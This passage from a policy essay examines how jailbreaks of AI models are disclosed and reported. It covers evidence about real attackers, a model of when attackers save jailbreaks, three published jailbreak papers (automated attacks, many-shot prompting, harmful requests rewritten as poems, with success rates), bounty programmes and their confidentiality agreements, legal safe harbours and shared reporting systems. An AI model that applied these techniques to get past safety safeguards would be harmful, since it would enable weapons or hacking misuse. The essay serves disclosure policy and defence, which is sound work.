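There is much less evidence about real attackers for AI than for software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention two examples from 2026. Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, was reportedly training members to jailbreak chatbots for help with troubleshooting weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. Some former members told interviewers that they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Russian cybercriminals also used jailbreaks in hacking.

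Both examples suggest that dangerous people want jailbreaks and can use them, which makes it harder to dismiss the subject as a hobby. They are much weaker evidence about whether publication helps attackers, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't report where either group got its methods. Publication helped Boko Haram's trainers if they copied prompts from the internet, but keeping researchers quiet would have made no difference if the trainers worked out their own. Training courses also spread a method within a group, so many members could use a single jailbreak, whether published or home-made.

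The examples also don't show how much the chatbots helped. A terrorist who gets a chatbot to discuss explosives may receive wrong instructions, or instructions he could have found elsewhere. A willingness to use chemical weapons, though alarming, isn't evidence that a model has brought anyone closer to making them.

The GAO's testers and FAR.AI both got past leading models' safeguards with common or mostly public techniques, and a criminal could presumably do the same. These results show what attackers could do with published methods, but not how often they use them or whether they would have given up without them.

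AI companies are well placed to find out because they can see the requests people send to their hosted models. If many accounts begin using a jailbreak's exact wording the day after someone posts it, those users almost certainly copied it. If a company finds the same method in its records from before the post, somebody discovered it independently or got it privately. Paraphrased versions are harder to classify. By comparing harmful use before and after publication, a company could estimate b/a for a real jailbreak, and it could publish the ratio without revealing the prompt.

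Such an estimate would still miss people who run downloaded models on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. It would also greatly overstate the harm from publication if it counted curious users as dangerous ones, because thousands of people may try a famous jailbreak for fun.

### Do skilled attackers save their best methods?

Few cases of serious misuse are known, possibly because jailbreaks, published or not, do little damage. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, offers another explanation. Using a jailbreak makes the company more likely to notice and block it, so a skilled attacker may save a good one until a more capable model makes it more valuable.

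The essay turns this into a small calculation. Suppose that an unused jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so that its chance of still working halves every h months. Suppose also that the gain from using it grows by one unit each time the models' abilities double, which takes τ months. An attacker who waits Δ months can then expect

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ),

and does best by waiting

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

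months, or by not waiting at all if this number is negative.

The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. If a jailbreak has a half-life of a year, the attacker should wait about 13 months to use it, which nearly doubles the expected gain. If the half-life is under three months, the attacker should use it immediately. The essay also cites an estimate that unknown software flaws survive for a median of about five years. A jailbreak that lasted as long would be worth saving for almost seven years, but it is hard to believe that a criminal who needs money would wait that long.

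The calculation leaves out several reasons attackers might act sooner. They may need money now, fear arrest, or expect a rival to use the same method and get it blocked. They can also use a jailbreak sparingly without revealing it, as most of the zero-day attackers in the Symantec records seem to have done with their exploits. Nobody has published a reliable half-life for secret jailbreaks. The essay presents its assumption about strategic attackers as a guess, though a reasonable one for well-funded groups.

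Its main point holds despite these objections. We would see little misuse if skilled attackers were waiting, had no good jailbreaks, had no interest in using them, or were using them unnoticed, so that observation does little to show which is true. The software record supports this caution, since 11 of the 18 zero-day attacks went unnoticed until someone searched old records for them.

The essay's explanation that attackers are waiting would become less convincing if they never seemed to act. With a half-life of a year, somebody who found a strong jailbreak in mid-2025 should have used it by the autumn of 2026. If companies search thoroughly and keep finding nothing while models become much more capable, the simpler explanation, that few dangerous people have good jailbreaks, will become more plausible. But a thorough search requires old records. Bilge and Dumitraș could look back over more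 than three years of downloads, whereas Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. Unless it stores suspicious conversations for longer, it could not find an attack that had gone unnoticed for months.

Attackers who save their methods for later also complicate the case against publication. They are above the Goldilocks zone, so they gain little from reading other people's jailbreaks, but they lose out if a researcher reports the one they were saving. In the essay's calculation, cutting the half-life of a saved method from a year to three months reduces the attacker's best expected gain from about 1.9 units to 1. A private report followed by a real fix would reduce that gain just as well as a public report, without giving the method to people who could never have found it themselves.

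## How is it decided what to disclose about an attack?

Whoever finds a jailbreak usually decides what to publish about it, unless they have signed an agreement that lets the company decide. Researchers have no settled rules to follow. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that people who test AI models disagreed about whether to warn companies before publishing and whether to release findings, methods or prompts at all.

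### Three jailbreak papers

Three papers show how far these choices differ. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a program that generates jailbreaks automatically. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024) announced a technique that worked on Anthropic's own models and on its competitors'. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) found that many models answered harmful requests written as poems.

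| Paper | Who heard first | What readers got | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | The companies hosting the closed models | The method, the code and a website with mild examples | More harmful examples |
| Anthropic | Academics and competing AI companies | A paper with the technical details | Nothing that Anthropic mentioned |
| Bisconti and colleagues | All the companies whose models they tested | Results and one harmless sample poem | The poems that produced the main result |

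Zou and colleagues, who included Carlini and Nasr, defended publishing their attack by arguing that any dedicated team could have worked out the method and that similar ones were already in print. They expected the attack to add little harm in the near term because so many hand-written jailbreaks were circulating. They thought the risk would grow once models began acting on their own, and wanted people to understand that risk before then.

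Publishing the code helped people who could never have written it, but it also gave other researchers a standard test. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 essay, notes that the field still measured robustness with the original program rather than its slightly improved successors. Once warned, the companies could block the exact text in the paper, but the code could produce almost unlimited new examples. Zou and colleagues doubted that anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

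Anthropic had found a flaw in its own product, so it could protect its models and brief its competitors before publishing. It published partly because it didn't have a complete fix. Training the model to refuse only delayed the jailbreak. Screening and modifying prompts cut the success rate from 61% to 2% in one test, but the company wanted others to look for better solutions. It also thought somebody else would soon discover such a simple technique, and hoped AI companies would get used to telling one another about jailbreaks.

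Anthropic's remaining reason for publishing was temporary. It judged that the models of 2024 did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks but that later ones might, so it was a good time to find and fix jailbreaks publicly. OpenAI now takes precautions against GPT-5.6 helping novices with biological threats, so a company that reasoned as Anthropic did in 2024 might now keep a similar jailbreak private until it had a fix.

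Bisconti and colleagues withheld their poems "to maintain safety" and printed one about baking a cake instead. Across 25 models, 62% of the answers to their 20 hand-written poems were unsafe. They also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests from an industry benchmark into verse, which raised the share of unsafe answers from 8% to 43%.

Withholding the poems gave limited protection, because the paper's title revealed the idea. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* pointed out that anyone who can write a few stanzas can try it. The hand-written poems may still have been worth withholding, since they worked more often than the automatically generated ones, though the two sets contained different requests. The eWeek article also reports that only Anthropic replied to the researchers' warning, saying it was reviewing the findings.

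Withholding the poems meant that outsiders couldn't repeat the main experiment. They could test the general claim with poems of their own, but a lower success rate might only mean that their poems were worse. Bisconti and colleagues chose judge models that anyone can download so that others could audit the marking, but an auditor would also need the poems and the models' answers. All three judges were among the 25 models being tested. The text also gives the success rate for Claude models as 45–55%, whereas the results table lists 10%, 35% and 45%. Readers can notice that discrepancy, but they can't check the table itself. Giving the poems to a few independent testers would have solved most of these problems without putting the poems on the internet.

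### Should researchers write fewer jailbreak papers?

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* argues that most new jailbreak papers teach readers very little. Early work revealed that a model's refusals can fail when someone changes the input, and that programs can find such changes at scale. Many later papers show only that a variation on a known method succeeds, say, 5% more often on models already known to be vulnerable. The essay compares this to the years research teams spent competing for slightly higher scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

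Its example of a healthier field is research on buffer overflows, a software flaw in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. After the first famous paper on exploiting them, the influential work found fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw or ways to defend against it, and researchers did not write hundreds of papers with one new example each. By that standard, a jailbreak paper should reveal a previously unknown weakness, and researchers who haven't found one should normally work on something else.

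The essay is mainly about wasted effort, but Rescorla's distinction between new types of flaw and new examples of old ones leads to similar advice on safety grounds.

Some unoriginal attacks are still worth publishing. Tramèr and colleagues used no new techniques against image classifiers, but their paper was valuable because it corrected false claims, which presumably fits the essay's call for high standards for defences. FAR.AI could compare four companies' models with little work because other people had published most of the techniques it used. However, that comparison needed a variety of attacks rather than many versions of the same one.

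The poetry study is a borderline case. Researchers already knew that unusual styles could get past safeguards, so the weakness was not entirely new. But the study showed that putting requests into verse raised the share of unsafe answers by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and by only 3 for Anthropic's. Both customers and the companies that did badly can use that information.

The essay is therefore more convincing as advice to academics choosing a project than as a rule for handling a jailbreak someone has already found. If the finder tells no one, the vulnerability stays open. A private report would let the company fix it without making the method public, if the company accepts such reports.

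### Where can people report a jailbreak?

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the options for reporting jailbreaks and concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for doing so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either have no programme for reporting flaws or have one that excludes jailbreaks and concentrates on problems such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts. Both writers have a stake in better terms for reporting, because Barton-Cooper has found serious jailbreaks himself and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for companies and governments. This work also means they have tried the channels they criticise.

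*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, found that Google's reward programme excludes only one of its four categories of prompt attack, getting the model to produce forbidden content. Reports of those attacks go to separate channels. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products.

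Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. They received no acknowledgement when they marked an answer as unsafe, and the form for illegal content included a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool had a place to describe the technique, so a researcher could report one bad answer but not explain how to produce hundreds. They also dispute Google's explanation, because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. FAR.AI's results partly support them, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already blocked public techniques that still worked on Gemini. If Google is right that repairs take a long time, it has more reason to find out early what needs repairing.

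SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. The report was serious, but one unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats reports in general.

Fear of lawsuits might partly explain companies' silence, though this motive has not been demonstrated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the records could help a victim prove negligence. Silence would also be a poor strategy, since the person who emailed the warning keeps a copy and a court may think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that acted on it.

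OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from one of the two programmes that might seem to cover them, a public one for safety problems that it launched in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). That programme does reward reports of prompt injections if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI's examples of unwanted reports are jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat facts that a search engine would find. Excluding these is a reasonable way to avoid a flood of trivial reports. The company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy, but serious jailbreaks often have no specific remedy, so people who find them can't rely on this exception.

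The other programme is private and pays for universal jailbreaks on biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five of its questions with a single prompt. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. A few weeks later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for bounties that run all year rather than for a month or two. OpenAI had already largely done this for biology, but it had no comparable standing programme for chemical weapons or hacking.

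Anthropic's bounty covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it too is open only to people whose applications the company accepts. Everyone else, at either company, can only try to reach the right team through a public form or a personal contact. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that in their experience it usually took a personal contact.

### What the confidentiality agreements cover

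OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their bounties to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lets participants say publicly that the programme exists, but a rule quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave bars them from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

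Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy is to protect the programme's confidentiality, which doesn't explain much, and OpenAI gave no reason in its July announcement. Some secrecy is easy to justify, though. A working prompt is dangerous until the company blocks it, and a detailed answer about a pathogen remains dangerous even after the prompt is blocked. Participants may also be testing unreleased products. In 2025, for example, Anthropic asked them to attack classifiers it had not yet deployed.

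None of those reasons requires a researcher to keep a jailbreak's existence secret forever. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder usually stays silent for only a few months and may tell other affected companies in the meantime. It is unclear whether the bounty agreements allow a finder to warn a competing company if the jailbreak also works on its model. By contrast, Anthropic asks anyone who finds an ordinary security flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each of them, under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*.

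The agreements also weaken the evidence that bounties provide. When a company announces that months of testing produced no universal jailbreak, the people best placed to contradict it have agreed not to, so readers have to take the company's word for the result. Anthropic has, however, disclosed successful attacks from its bounties.

When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 biology bounty, commenters on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, were mostly critical. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, they objected that the non-disclosure agreement silenced participants, that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report anything. One wrote that the subject was well within their interests but "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". These comments don't show how many capable testers stayed away. Moussouris has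 made the same complaint about software, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose loosening the agreements rather than abolishing them. Companies would keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and let them inform governments and other affected companies. A tester could then announce that she had broken a model's biology safeguards in June and that the company took three weeks to fix them. The public would learn a good deal about the model without attackers getting much help.

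### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

The company that made the model usually decides, and it has a reason to prefer a low severity rating. Gleave reports that even FAR.AI, with its contacts and reputation, finds that companies listen but dispute how severe its findings are. He says they also decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act. A jailbreak that one company considers critical may hardly interest another.

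Companies know which abilities their other safeguards cover, and they employ or hire specialists who can tell a dangerous answer about chemistry from one that only looks impressive. This is a reason to consult them, but not to give them the final decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their marking criteria and to let an independent expert hear appeals. Published statistics would show if company leaders overruled the expert.

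Detailed grading criteria for biological weapons could be hazardous, because a list of the details that earn full marks is also a list of what an attacker needs to learn. A company could still publish general criteria, as Anthropic did with its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and show the detailed ones only to participants.

### Legal protection for testers

Jailbreaking a model generally breaks the company's terms of service, even if the person intends to report the result, and the company can close the account or sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, people doing good-faith research had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In the one case they described, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The suspensions came without warning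 or refunds and soon cost him hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues withheld details of most other cases to protect the people involved, and acknowledged that their informal evidence left out anyone the rules had deterred from starting.

They asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure rules, which might require the tester to keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise these testers' accounts, and would restore any it had closed by mistake. Under the proposal, the company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Anthropic and Meta reserved for themselves at the time.

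OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced a paper by 34 specialists in computing, law and policy that asked for the same protections and for shared systems for reporting flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published standard terms that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith AI research and protect the people who do it. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne had also pressed the US Justice Department to explain how its 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers applies to AI.

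A company's promise binds only that company, and it can't protect a tester from criminal prosecution, for example over illegal images that a model produces during a test. An attacker might also pose as a researcher to claim this protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, so someone who misuses a jailbreak loses it in court. That works for lawsuits because courts judge what people did after they have done it.

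It works less well for accounts, because a company has to decide whether to close one during the attack, when it can't yet know who the attacker is. A criminal who obtained an account exempt from suspension could retry as often as he liked. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profit organisations vouch for researchers and take responsibility for misuse. This would reduce the danger but do little for hobbyists, who find many of the jailbreaks and have nobody to vouch for them.

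### Anthropic's open channel for hacking jailbreaks

After the government forced Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in that model. It also promised to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the reporting terms as much more open than usual. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and send the same jailbreak to other companies.

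This removes the worst features of the private bounties, but only for one subject and one model. Reporters are not paid. Anthropic has warned that a lack of well-paid, legitimate ways to report jailbreaks may tempt people to sell them to criminals, and a jailbreak that unlocked Fable 5's best hacking abilities could presumably find a buyer. The company still grades the reports, and a finder who disagrees with it about timing can do little except publish anyway.

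Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biology because of outside pressure, not because the dangers differ. The sequence of events supports their view, but the dangers may differ too. Details of how a model found a flaw in software do little harm once its maker has repaired the flaw, whereas instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. That justifies keeping the answers secret in both programmes, but not turning away people who want to report a biology jailbreak.

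### One report for many companies

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and the finder has to tell each company separately. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that the 12 reporting systems they studied asked for very different information. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, had 53. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers also found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that warning a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

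Their remedy is FLARE-AI, an open-source website released in July 2026. The reporter first states whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The site doesn't accept reports involving such material, because possessing the evidence can be a crime, and directs people to the proper authorities instead. For other flaws, the reporter answers six to about 30 questions, and the site produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. The reporter can download it and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies and databases.

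One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has helped software makers coordinate repairs since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says the center's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where they see a need, arrange disclosure with every affected company. They can also give a flaw a public identification number, as they do for software. Because an independent body is also handling the report, a single developer can't easily suppress it.

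FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened, and it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Its creators tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads more people to report flaws or companies to fix them faster. A better form also can't make a company act on the reports it receives. Google advised on the design, but at the time of the study its reward programme still excluded jailbreaks that produce forbidden content.

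Making reports easy to distribute also creates risks. A detailed report of a jailbreak explains how to use it, and the site automatically suggests incident databases among the recipients, some of which publish what they receive. A hurried reporter who forgets to untick a box could make a working jailbreak public. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution system if it lacks proper access controls. They do not store reports centrally, so someone who broke into the site would not find a collection of unfixed flaws.

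### A shared clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create an independent organisation to receive jailbreaks all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited time to fix the problem. After that, the organisation would help the finder publish, pay the finder a reward from a fund the companies supported, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks it received, how serious they were and how long each company took to fix them.

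Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the group behind the 2025 paper was already discussing a trial of a "Disclosure Coordination Center" with partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks, though the public can't see how much they use it. Anthropic has also promised to take part in a US government clearinghouse for cybersecurity flaws, which an executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for.

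A clearinghouse would address several current problems, since companies would no longer grade jailbreaks of their own models or decide when the finders could speak about them. Outsiders could also check companies' claims of quick fixes against the repair times.

The main danger is a leak like the one that ended the PHP embargo. Suppose each organisation that learns of a jailbreak has a 2% chance of leaking it. If three organisations know, the chance that at least one leaks is about 6%, but if 30 know, it is about 45%. A jailbreak with no known fix might also have to stay secret for months. The clearinghouse could limit the risk by sending the full prompt only to companies with models it had confirmed to be vulnerable, and a summary to everyone else.

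If the companies fund the clearinghouse, they could threaten to withdraw their funding when its statistics embarrass them. A government could fund it instead, but foreign developers might not trust it, and some officials might prefer to keep a useful jailbreak for their own intelligence agencies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearinghouse to check the identity of everyone who submits a report. That would discourage time-wasters and criminals, but also researchers who would report only anonymously because they fear legal trouble.

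Three days after their essay appeared, another proposal for sharing information became public. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) describes a draft framework for reporting and jointly analysing security incidents that involve AI agents, written by the chipmaker NVIDIA and the other members of an industry alliance. The framework is mainly for learning from breaches that have already happened, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak before anyone has misused it would still need one of the other channels.
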